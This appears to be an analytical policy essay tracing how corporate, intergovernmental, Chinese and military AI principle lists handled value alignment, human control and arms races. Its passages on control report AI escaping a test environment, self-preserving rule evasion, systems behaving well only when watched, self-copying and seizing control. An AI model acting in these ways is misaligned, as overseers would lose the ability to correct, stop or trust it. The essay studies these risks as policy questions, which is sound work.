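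Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, mentions a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argues that democracies should lead. It adds that governments and standards bodies had by then published their own frameworks. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came just weeks into Donald Trump's presidency. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove the motive. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the announcement barely referred to the dropped promises. The privacy group EPIC also objected, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), that the new wording was vague enough to permit military uses.

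According to the senator's letter, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind co-wrote the announcement. He had signed the Asilomar principles, which include one on autonomous weapons. Dropping a ban on weapons work does not strictly contradict that principle, since many weapons are not autonomous. But Google gave competition between countries, which the Asilomar list treats as a danger, as one reason for revising its own principles.

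In the same announcement Google described an update to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of internal procedures for its most capable models. The update deals with "the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control". Google weakened the wording on control in its public principles on the same day it adopted the strong sense of the idea in a technical document. The company had not lost interest in control, though its principles alone would suggest it had. A framework with tests and procedures may well constrain engineers more than a sentence in a list, but far fewer people will read it and notice if it changes.

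### OpenAI's charter and what followed

OpenAI's 2018 charter is entirely about AGI. In its best-known clause, OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

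No other company list discussed here goes nearly as far to prevent a race. Yet OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Although OpenAI hoped to prevent a race, the charter also commits it to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that a laboratory without such capabilities would have too little influence.

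The charter has surprisingly little on the other two ideas. "Value-aligned" describes the rival project, so the people running that project have to share OpenAI's values, but no clause requires an AGI's goals to match anyone's. OpenAI does commit to the research needed "to make AGI safe", which presumably includes alignment, though the charter doesn't specify it. The charter also has no clause about people stopping or correcting an AGI.

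In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles, on democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to continue "great work on technical alignment", which is clearer than anything in the charter. The charter's promise to stop and assist a rival is missing. Instead, OpenAI expects to need at times to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious alignment or safety problems. Euronews (2026) compared the two texts and highlighted the new emphasis on society's need to understand and integrate each level of AI capability as it arrives.

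Altman also writes that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he does not mention the missing clause. The charter was still on the company's website that June, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise. But that month OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guided its work.

OpenAI did not give human control a prominent place until November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It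 did not say what the first limit would be or who would enforce it. The proposal is not a list of principles, but it covers human control and competition between companies, two subjects that the April list had left out or weakened. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind.

| Text | Value alignment | Human control | Arms race in weapons | Race to develop AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
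| IEEE, 2016 | Kept | Kept | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| IEEE, 2019 | Narrowed | Narrowed | Removed with its chapter | Removed with the AGI chapter |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft, 2018 | Absent | No principle of its own; closest to accountability | Absent | Absent |
| Google, 2018 | Absent | Kept, on a generous reading | Narrowed | Absent |
| Google, 2025 | Narrowed | Narrowed | Removed | Absent |
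| OpenAI, 2018 | Narrowed | Absent | Absent | Kept |
| Altman, April 2026 | Kept | Absent | Absent | Narrowed |

### Why the companies wrote such different lists

Google's weapons clause has the best-documented cause. Thousands of employees objected to a contract, and the leadership responded by drafting principles that included a promise about weapons. The protest also helps to explain the purpose of the rest of the list, because the employees were angry about drones and Google could answer them without discussing superintelligence.

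Recruitment might have mattered too, since a promise to put safety ahead of winning could attract researchers who worry about AGI. But neither OpenAI nor Google gives hiring as a reason, and the charter mentions employees only in a sentence about conflicts of interest.

OpenAI probably wrote its charter as it did because it expected somebody to build AGI. A company that doesn't expect AGI has no reason to promise how it will behave when AGI is close. This explanation fits Google's list less well, because Google owned DeepMind, whose founders had signed the 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI. The IEEE's committee on AGI praised DeepMind in 2016 for already having a review board. People at Google shared OpenAI's expectation, but the principles had to suit the whole company, most of which had nothing to do with AGI.

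The wording of the lists suggests that audience mattered a lot. Google's 2018 text opens with spam-free email. Microsoft's *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI* presents the six principles as especially important now that AI is common in "the products and services we use". By contrast, OpenAI's 2018 charter does not contain "customer", "user" or "product". Its 2026 list has a lot about users and products but lacks the charter's promise to stop competing. OpenAI still expected AGI, so a change of business explains the loss of that promise better than a change of belief does. OpenAI's list still differs from Microsoft's, as none of its five principles is about fairness or privacy.

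Legal risk probably pushed product companies towards privacy. The IEEE's 2016 draft discusses the EU's new data protection law and predicts that handling personal data well will help companies stand out in the market. No comparable law required a company to keep a superintelligence under control, so its lawyers had less reason to ask for a clause about that. But fear of liability can also encourage caution about AGI. The IEEE's AGI committee recommended review boards partly because they protect institutions and researchers from lawsuits and reputational damage.

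Competition law is a more specific obstacle to promises about races, because rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, Yildirim (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, and that the companies' talk of antitrust made many people suspect ulterior motives. This evidence from 2026 does not show that anybody kept a race clause out of the Partnership's tenets ten years earlier.

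How much a company must give up to keep a promise may matter as much as any of these. Google's ban on weapons ruled out contracts that it could have signed at once. OpenAI's promise required almost no sacrifice in 2018, when AGI seemed far away, but by 2026 it might have obliged a very large company to abandon its main business and help a competitor. A more charitable explanation is that the clause was written for a situation with a single leader whom everyone else could assist, and it offers little guidance when several companies are close together. OpenAI's argument for shared limits fits that explanation. So does its statement, reported by Constantin, that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost" after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

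## Why did human control survive in governments' lists when value alignment did not?

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU's experts published their guidelines, 42 countries adopted AI principles prepared by the OECD, the first AI standard agreed between governments. The G20, whose members include China and Russia, adopted the principles within three weeks. In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a much longer text. Each of these texts includes some form of human control, but none requires an AI system's goals to match human values.

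Human control survived in governments' lists partly because the version they adopted was much more limited than what the drafters at Asilomar or the IEEE's committee on AGI had in mind.

### "Human determination" in the OECD's principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for everyone who develops or runs AI, followed by five recommendations to governments. Human control appears in the second principle, which lists values that "AI actors" should respect, from freedom and dignity to labour rights. To protect these values, the actors should adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", in the original wording that the OECD (2024) reproduced in a review for its member governments. The other four principles cover, in order, benefits such as growth and well-being; giving people enough information to challenge what an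 AI system decides about them; robustness, security and safety; and the accountability of the people behind the systems.

The 2019 text narrowed human control rather severely. Human determination means that a person decides, but the words "such as" made it only one example of a safeguard, and the clause limited all safeguards to what was appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. A city that used software to rank applications for social housing could comply by having an official confirm each ranking, by letting disappointed applicants appeal to an official, or by arguing that some other safeguard was enough in its context. The principle on safety relied on record-keeping and risk management, and no clause required that anyone be able to stop a system.

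The OECD's principles mention values often, including "human-centred values" in a heading. But they place the duty to respect those values on the organisations and people who deploy or operate AI, and they do not address the goals that a system pursues. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system helps to explain this omission, because it described a machine that works towards "human-defined objectives". If people set the goals, it is natural to regulate what people do. But people can define an objective and still not get what they want, as happened to the designers of the boat-racing program that went round in circles.

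In November 2023 the OECD removed "human-defined" from its definition of an AI system, which now refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective is one that nobody wrote down, which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. The governments accepted this idea in the definition but did not add a principle to deal with it.

### Where the phrase probably came from

The OECD's committee on digital policy decided in May 2018 to form a group of experts, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), which had two staff members in the group, the OECD then reviewed the group's proposals and developed them into the final principles. Government delegates approved a draft in March. A clause could therefore have been dropped by the experts or later by the governments.

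The OECD's list of the group's members has 55 names, 31 of them in national delegations. The rest came from the European Commission, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind attended as invited experts, so two companies that expected AGI had a seat. The Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Cambridge centre for existential risk had none. It is unclear whether Clark or Harding asked for a clause on alignment. In a 2019 paper on the group's deliberations, the OECD emphasized its definition of an AI system and its account of a system's life cycle.

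One member, Marc Rotenberg, had a text ready. He headed the privacy group EPIC and represented CSISAC, the council through which civil society groups advise the OECD. In October 2018 The Public Voice, an EPIC project, released its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of twelve rights, duties and prohibitions for automated decisions. One reads, "All individuals have the right to a final determination made by a person."

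In a notice to its members, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), CSISAC announced a plan to propose the guidelines as a reference for OECD policy. EPIC (2018) reported that Rotenberg went to Paris in November and urged the OECD's member countries to endorse them. Six months later, the OECD's principles included "human determination". The OECD probably got the phrase from the guidelines, since it is unusual and Rotenberg was close to the drafting, but no document confirms this. In *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019), CSISAC claimed a "key role" in developing the principles, but it had an obvious interest in doing so and did not mention the phrase.

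If this is how the phrase reached governments' lists, they left out a stronger one, the "termination obligation" that comes last in the twelve guidelines. An October 2018 draft on EPIC's website requires an institution to terminate an AI system "if it will lose control of the system". According to The Public Voice's explanatory memorandum, the obligation presumes that systems must remain within human control, and a system should be terminated if that is no longer possible. The draft's future tense is the better wording, because an institution that has already lost control of a system, in the strong sense, cannot terminate it.

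The OECD's experts could also draw on a Japanese draft, published in July 2017, with nine principles for AI research and development. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report* lists "controllability" as the third. In the commentary, Japan asked developers to check that people could suspend a system, cut it off from the network or repair it. According to the OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines*, an entry in its policy database, Japan had prepared the draft as a basis for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. Osamu Sudoh, who chaired the conference that wrote the draft, belonged to the OECD's expert group.

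So at least two members knew of texts with a clause allowing people to switch a system off, and the 2019 principles had no such clause. Because those members knew of the clause, its absence is better evidence of a choice than it would be otherwise. We can still only guess who made the choice and whether anyone argued about it.

### What the G20 and UNESCO adopted

On 9 June 2019 the G20's digital economy ministers attached the OECD's principles to their statement almost word for word, including the phrase "capacity for human determination" and the same qualifications (G20, 2019). They supported the five principles but only took note of the five recommendations to governments, and they described the annex as non-binding. Because the annex is a copy, it is not evidence that a second group of governments had thought about human control and reached the same view.

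The G20 annex shows what governments with very different political systems would accept. It calls for respect for "democratic values", even though China, Russia and Saudi Arabia belong to the G20. They presumably accepted the phrase because each government interprets it in its own way and faces no penalty for ignoring it.

UNESCO appointed 24 experts to draft its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which governments then negotiated. One of its ten principles, "Human oversight and determination", combines the EU's term with the OECD's. This may not be a coincidence, as a UNESCO official, Moez Chakchouk, had been a member of the OECD's expert group.

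UNESCO's principle covers more than its title suggests. People may hand over control in limited contexts because a machine does the job better, but the decision to do so must remain theirs, and as a rule they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. Elsewhere the Recommendation calls for humans to make the final decision wherever the effects would be hard to reverse. The member states also wanted oversight by the public, which most lists lack, as well as by individual supervisors. The text is close to Asilomar's principle on delegating decisions and, like it, doesn't address what happens if a system resists correction after people have delegated to it. UNESCO therefore also narrowed the idea of human control, though less than the OECD did.

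UNESCO's reason for human oversight was legal. Under its Recommendation, member states should make sure that a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company, is answerable for every stage of an AI system's life. The Recommendation also has a passage on the long term, but it concerns the possibility that AI will unsettle people's sense of their own agency and worth, which is a different risk from loss of control.

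### The clause on decommissioning

In May 2024 the OECD's governments changed the wording on human control in two places, and the changes point in opposite directions.

In the principle on rights and values, the governments replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", a term the EU's experts had used for one of their requirements. The new clause also mentions misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. Overseeing decisions is a smaller role than making them, although "agency" is vague enough to cover more. The governments may not have felt they were giving up much. The 2024 review sorts national policies under this principle into five groups: human rights, privacy, quality labels, bias and democratic values. None of the five is about making sure that a person decides. Judging by the review, governments had done little in the name of human determination during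 the five years it was in the text.

The governments added a clause to the safety principle saying there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system if it risks causing undue harm or exhibits "undesired behaviour". Behaviour can be undesired without harming anybody, so the clause would cover a system that had begun to pursue the wrong goal but had not yet done any damage. The OECD's introduction to the text adds that this should happen "by human interaction", but the clause itself omits those words, so on a strict reading, an automatic cut-off could satisfy it. The clause also includes the usual qualifier "as appropriate".

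Unusually, the OECD recorded its reason for this addition. During the review, it proposed the clause "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems" and cited the AI safety summit Britain held in November 2023. The clause is broad enough to cover the strong sense of human control, which the drafters had in mind, so the 2024 text keeps the idea.

The same review includes evidence about value alignment from a questionnaire that the OECD sent to government delegates in December 2023, part of which came from a G7 survey on generative AI. Asked about priorities for the most advanced systems, governments put "governance" and "responsible use" at the top of those they considered important. The safety of people came next, followed by "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values", which is nearly the wording of the Asilomar principle. Although officials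 called this strong idea important, the review recommended changes on disinformation, misuse, intellectual property and the environment, but none on alignment.

The OECD does not say how many governments answered this question, so the strength of the evidence is uncertain. Of the 46 countries that had signed up to the principles, seventeen answered the question on opportunities and only seven answered the one on risks. Still, the evidence makes it hard to argue that governments simply found the phrase unacceptable.

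The drafters may have believed that the text already covered value alignment. Elsewhere in the review, "values-alignment" means promoting human rights, and the examples include a French framework for face recognition and a compulsory impact assessment for algorithms in Dutch public bodies. Someone who understands alignment in that weak sense has no reason to ask for a clause on it, because the second principle is almost entirely about human rights.

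The OECD also had people who could have explained the difference. According to the OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023), its new expert group on the future of AI had three co-chairs, including Francesca Rossi and Stuart Russell, on whose work the argument for alignment partly rests. Their presence shows that alignment had defenders inside the organisation, but not that the group contributed to the revision.

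### From stopping a machine to checking a decision

The demand for human control shrank over several texts. Together, the Asilomar list and the IEEE's 2016 draft had covered everything from the choice to delegate through to shutting a system down. The Public Voice kept a duty to shut systems down, but covered only systems that affect people's rights. It also included an individual's right to a human decision.

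Its memorandum then loosened this right for practical reasons. In a self-driving car, a person cannot make a decision before each automated one, so in such cases the right requires that a person assess the outcome after the system has failed. This is sensible, but reviewing a crash gives people much less power than controlling the car. The OECD adopted the human decision as an example of a safeguard, and the EU's experts wrote of oversight. Human control of a system had thus narrowed to control of a decision, and eventually often to only the review of a decision.

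Human control eventually became a legal requirement for oversight, although the drafters did not each simply copy the previous text, and UNESCO's 2021 text is broader than the OECD's from 2019. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores credit, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

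This is far more than any principle list had achieved. A company can ignore "capacity for human determination" without consequence, but it risks a large fine if it ignores Article 14. The article also requires companies to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. But awareness doesn't remove the bias, and an overseer with two hundred cases to clear by the end of the day has good reason to agree with the machine.

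Even a diligent overseer would miss some failures. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag suspicious claims, and a caseworker reviews every flag and can overrule any of them. She never sees the fraudulent claims that the software didn't flag. She may also not notice that it flags single mothers twice as often as other people, because each file looks plausible by itself. Someone would have to examine thousands of cases together to find that pattern. The Act's separate requirements on data, testing and monitoring may catch it even when human oversight does not.

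Other failures are harder to fix with more rules of the same kind. The overseer judges a system by its behaviour, so a system that behaves well only while people are watching would pass. Anyone relying on the stop button assumes that the machine has no means or reason to keep people from pressing it, which the IEEE's committee did not want to take for granted. Article 14 applies to systems in use, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so a developer could lose control of a model in its own laboratory without any Article 14 overseer being involved. The overseer also doesn't decide whether the office should have given the task to software at all, which is the question the Asilomar clause began with.

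### Why control was easier to adopt

Human control already had a place in law. Since May 2018, the EU's data protection law had given people a right not to be subject to certain purely automated decisions, and a right to have a human intervene. The Public Voice presented its guidelines at the international conference of data protection commissioners that October. The guidelines listed this law among their references, along with the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention. In its memorandum, The Public Voice justified human determination on grounds of accountability, since people, not machines, are responsible for automated decisions. It also called the duty to terminate a system "the ultimate statement of accountability".

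The Japanese proposal had similar roots. *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, an earlier paper from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, recommended that countries refer to the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as they worked towards common rules for AI. An official writing AI principles in this way would start from texts about how organisations treat people.

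Administrative law gave governments another reason to keep human control. When an authority turns down an application, the applicant can normally ask who decided and on what grounds, and a court needs an answer. Norway's law on public administration, for example, requires authorities to explain decisions about particular people, whether or not they used software. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions by federal bodies requires a human to make the final decision in those with the greatest impact. Liability is a similar reason, as UNESCO's text makes clear, because somebody has to pay compensation and a machine can't.

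Unlike human control, value alignment had no established place in law. Courts had considered whether a machine's owner was negligent, but never whether the machine's goals were the right ones. To adopt the idea, a ministry would have had to decide who owed the duty, how to check that it was met, and who could complain if it wasn't.

The G20's annex counts against the more common explanation, which is that alignment raises the question of whose values, and governments could never agree on an answer. The question is hard, and participants at Asilomar had raised it within days. But governments that disagree about nearly everything political accepted "democratic values", "fairness" and "social justice" in a single principle of the annex. If vague wording allowed them to agree on those terms, it could have allowed them to agree on "human values", as it did the scientists at Asilomar. UNESCO's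 members also agreed on a list of values for 193 countries.

Human control also leaves open which humans have control. The user of a system, the company that made it and the government of the country may all want control, and their claims may conflict. The question is easier to overlook with "human control" because the word "human" seems to settle it.

Technical difficulty alone does not seem to explain why these governments left out alignment, because they accepted explainability, which was at least as hard to achieve with the systems of 2019. They asked for explainability only as far as the state of the art allowed, and they could have done the same with alignment.

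The legal explanation therefore has the best support, since the drafters gave legal reasons for the clauses on control. It explains both why control survived and the form it took. Data protection law protects people from decisions, so the clause derived from it concerns decisions. The legal explanation is weaker on why nobody added alignment in 2024, when governments had called it important and the OECD was writing a clause that did not derive from privacy law. By then, officials could point to a summit about losing control, but not to one about whose values a machine should have.

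### What "controllable" means in China

On 25 May 2019, three days after the OECD's governments adopted their principles, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles. The academy, a research institute supported by China's science ministry and the city, issued the text with two universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at one of the two institutes, led the drafting.

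The list is closer to Asilomar's than any of the intergovernmental texts are. It includes calls for continued research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and for cooperation to "avoid malicious AI race". Its requirement that AI research conform to human values is broad, but it applies to researchers. The list also includes controllability, along with robustness and reliability, among the qualities that developers should keep improving.

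Less than four weeks later, an expert committee under the science ministry published eight national governance principles. Xue Lan, a professor of public policy, chaired the committee, and Zeng was a member. The principles do not mention AGI or superintelligence by name, though the committee wanted continuing research into the risks of "more advanced" AI. They also have no clause on races. The two texts are separate, so this does not count as a removal, but at least one person who wrote the race clause in May was on the committee that published the June principles without one.

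| Chinese text | Who issued it | Human control | Long-term risk | Race avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | A research institute, with universities and companies | Narrowed | Kept, with AGI and superintelligence named | Kept |
| National governance principles, 2019 | Expert committee under the science ministry | Narrowed | Narrowed to "more advanced" AI | Absent |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | The same committee | Kept | Narrowed to potential risks in general | Absent |
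| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | The Chinese government | Kept | Absent as a separate demand | Absent |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | National cybersecurity standards committee | Kept | Kept | No principle on it |
| Second version of the framework, 2025 | The same committee, with other bodies | Kept | Kept | No principle on it |

The word "controllable" has different meanings in these texts. In the Beijing principles, it describes a property that engineers build into a system. The national principles use it in the phrase "secure and controllable", which was already established in Chinese technology policy. In the mid-2010s, regulators had applied the phrase to equipment in banks and other sensitive places, partly to mean that it did not depend on foreign suppliers. A Chinese official reading the phrase in 2019 could well have thought first of the country's control over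 its technology, rather than anyone's control over a machine. The principle itself covers reliability, auditing and supervision, but does not specify who supervises.

The ethical norms of 2021 are much more definite. They give users the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction at any time and to suspend a system's operation at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. On paper this goes further than the OECD's 2019 wording, which gave nobody a right to stop a system. But the norms contain no procedure for an ordinary customer to suspend a system that a bank or a police force runs.

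Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road programme. It repeats that AI must always remain under human control, and adds that people should be able to review, monitor and trace it. It also calls for respect for each country's sovereignty over AI and opposes exclusive blocs and technological barriers, which at the time meant mainly American restrictions on chip exports. The initiative calls for prudence in military uses, but not for an end to competition in AI, since China was objecting to being held back in that competition.

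Both safety frameworks fully adopt the strong sense of control. The 2024 version lists future risks that include AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, seeking power and trying to seize control from people. In 2025 the committee made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles and linked such loss to threats to human survival. The duties fall on developers, service providers and the authorities that supervise them, so users, who had the right to stop a system in 2021, are again less prominent. The country's internet regulator, which also controls what people may publish, guided both frameworks.

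The Chinese regulator's binding 2023 rules for public services that generate text and images require providers to uphold "core socialist values". This is value alignment in the weak sense, since it concerns what a chatbot produces and not what a system might pursue, but it shows that a state with an official set of values can settle whose values to use by naming its own. Agreeing on values with others is harder, and the initiative that China addressed to the rest of the world lists peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom instead.

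Only the Beijing principles, the one text in the table issued by a research institute, have a clause against an AI race. The institute depended on official support, so its authors were hardly independent of the state, but like the scientists at Asilomar, they were not writing on a state's behalf.

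## Why is avoiding an arms race so rare in governments' lists?

Two of the Asilomar principles concern races. Under one, states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and under the other, developers should not cut corners on safety to finish first. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, though mostly in terms of human control. They have held no comparable negotiation about the race among developers, and several governments that publish AI principles also have strategies for winning it.

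### "Meaningful human control" in Geneva

The Geneva talks come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed that people keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. States have never agreed on a definition. Supporters generally mean that whoever orders an attack understands how the weapon will behave, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and can step in. Some would add a limit on time. In its summary of the 2019 talks, the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems records the view that human judgement must be close in time to the attack to be meaningful (GGE on LAWS, 2019).

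Such a rule would only partly restrain an arms race. States could still compete to build more and better drones, as long as people directed them. But it would rule out weapons that pick their own targets faster than a person can follow, which are the weapons a military would most fear facing without having its own.

In 2019 the group completed a list of 11 guiding principles, ten of which states had agreed on in 2018. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, summarises them as holding that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The Arms Control Association quotes the central clause, that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* describes the principle added in 2019, under which "human-machine interaction" should ensure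 that any use of the weapons is lawful. None of the 11 contains the words "human control" or mentions an arms race, although under one of them states should consider the risk of proliferation when they develop such weapons.

Responsibility is a weaker demand than control. An officer who lays a minefield is responsible for it but cannot control who steps on a mine.

Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, gives a campaigner's account of how the stronger phrase, "human control", was lost. The United States, France, Russia and Britain objected to every reference to human control and would accept only "consideration of the human element". The phrase was removed from the draft report early, and Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa failed to get it restored before the meeting ended at 3:08 a.m. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a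 single government could have kept it out. France objected even though, as Acheson notes, its armed forces minister had publicly promised earlier that year that no machine would "escape any form of human control".

Acheson's explanation is that these governments were already paying for weapons with less human control, and the article cites a British call for proposals on unmanned systems from the week before. The governments themselves argued that existing law is enough, and Russia and the United States were still arguing this in 2026, according to ThePrint. There is also a practical objection that a strict reading of "control" might forbid a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because it has to fire before a sailor could approve each shot. That is a good reason to define the phrase carefully, but not to keep it out of a non-binding report.

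By 2025 the word was back with a qualifier. The experts' draft called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes delegations debating what that phrase meant. The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) includes the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

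In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch was not very concerned about the choice between "meaningful" and "context-appropriate", but it had two other concerns. The draft required states to preserve control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. The drafters had also deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Nobody can control a weapon whose effects they can't predict, so this deletion may have weakened the idea of human control more than the change of adjective did.

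At the group's last session before the November 2026 conference, some states were still limiting what they had agreed to. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also did not want any of the group's work to become the basis for a binding treaty. On another point, the chair recorded a more demanding understanding that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended, so a manufacturer could not escape the rules by describing an autonomous weapon as something else.

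### What states decided in November 2026

The experts' previous task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The campaign counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of those elements. A year earlier, 42 states had joined a statement at the talks.

On 21 November, after an all-night session, the CCW's review conference gave the experts a new task. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, but they have not settled whether it will be legally binding. They have moved from writing parts of a text to writing a whole one, and each of the 128 parties keeps its veto. An overwhelming majority had wanted to negotiate a treaty, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico,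 wanted it finished within a year.

Journalists disagree about whether the conference failed and who was to blame. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. JURIST also blames the United States in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Science Diplomat, which presents the outcome as an advance, reports that the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Although Russia objected the loudest on the last night, the American proposal suggests that it was not alone in wanting to avoid a treaty.

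### How the Pentagon wrote its principles

Since 2012, a US Defense Department directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is easy to miss that the directive uses "judgment" rather than "control". PBS's news report *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* said the directive "requires humans to be in control of automated weapons", which is more than the department had promised.

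In 2018 the US Defense Department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose principles for all military AI. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the request to the revolt at Google over Project Maven. The department needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared that more of them would refuse to work for it. According to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, the board cut 25 draft principles to five: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

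Human control is mainly in the fifth. Danny Hillis, a computer designer on the board, told its meeting that AI systems find "very tricky ways" around the rules he gives them, and that some of their behaviour is "kind of self-preserving". He said he had seen a mild version of the problem. He wanted an off switch that a person or another machine could trigger, which is control in the strong sense.

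The board changed this clause just before approving it. GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* reproduces the earlier wording, under which systems should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehave. Klare reports that some members thought this left too much to chance, so the board specified "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

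The Defense Innovation Board still did not demand that every system have an off switch. A footnote in its *AI Principles* (2019) explains that the military already uses weapons without AI that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", and that a higher standard for AI could constrain it. In the same footnote, the board conceded that worries about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". The board seems to have taken loss of control seriously, but would not hold weapons with AI to a higher standard than weapons without it. The comparison is imperfect, because a missile without AI does not acquire new behaviour after launch.

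Four months later, the U.S. Department of Defense adopted an edited version of the five principles, which it set out in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Part of the text | Board's proposal, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who exercises judgement | "Human beings" | "DoD personnel" |
| What they are responsible for | Development, deployment, use and outcomes | Development, deployment and use |
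| Unintended bias | Avoid it | Minimise it |
| What systems should detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How to stop a system | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| When to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

The department went most of the way back to the wording that the board had thought too weak. Dropping "human or automated" changed less than it seems, since the phrase already allowed deactivation without a human. But no other words in the clause mentioned a person, and without them it is unclear whether the ability to deactivate belongs to the department or to the machine. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre, explained only that "there has to be a way" to do it.

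"Escalatory" was more specific. Klare thought this principle mattered most to arms controllers because it bears on whether commanders can keep a crisis, especially a nuclear one, from escalating by accident. The adopted clause still covers unintended escalation as a form of unintended behaviour, but an engineer writing tests from the 2020 text has less reason to think of it. The department did not explain its edits. Lawyers may have made some of them, particularly the deletion of "outcomes", because an officer can answer more easily for how he used a weapon than for everything that followed.

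Both versions therefore kept human control, though the second worded it more loosely. Neither has a principle on arms races. The board knew of the idea, since its report lists the Asilomar principles among those it had looked at and calls the Geneva list the closest to its own. The board did recommend research on "AI competitive and escalatory dynamics", on avoiding dangerous proliferation and on commitments from which rival nations could all benefit. But it put this among 12 recommendations about training, testing and committees, and the report's opening pages describe a competitive advantage in AI as essential to national security. When Mark Esper, the defense secretary, announced the adopted text, he said that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI" to prevail on future battlefields.

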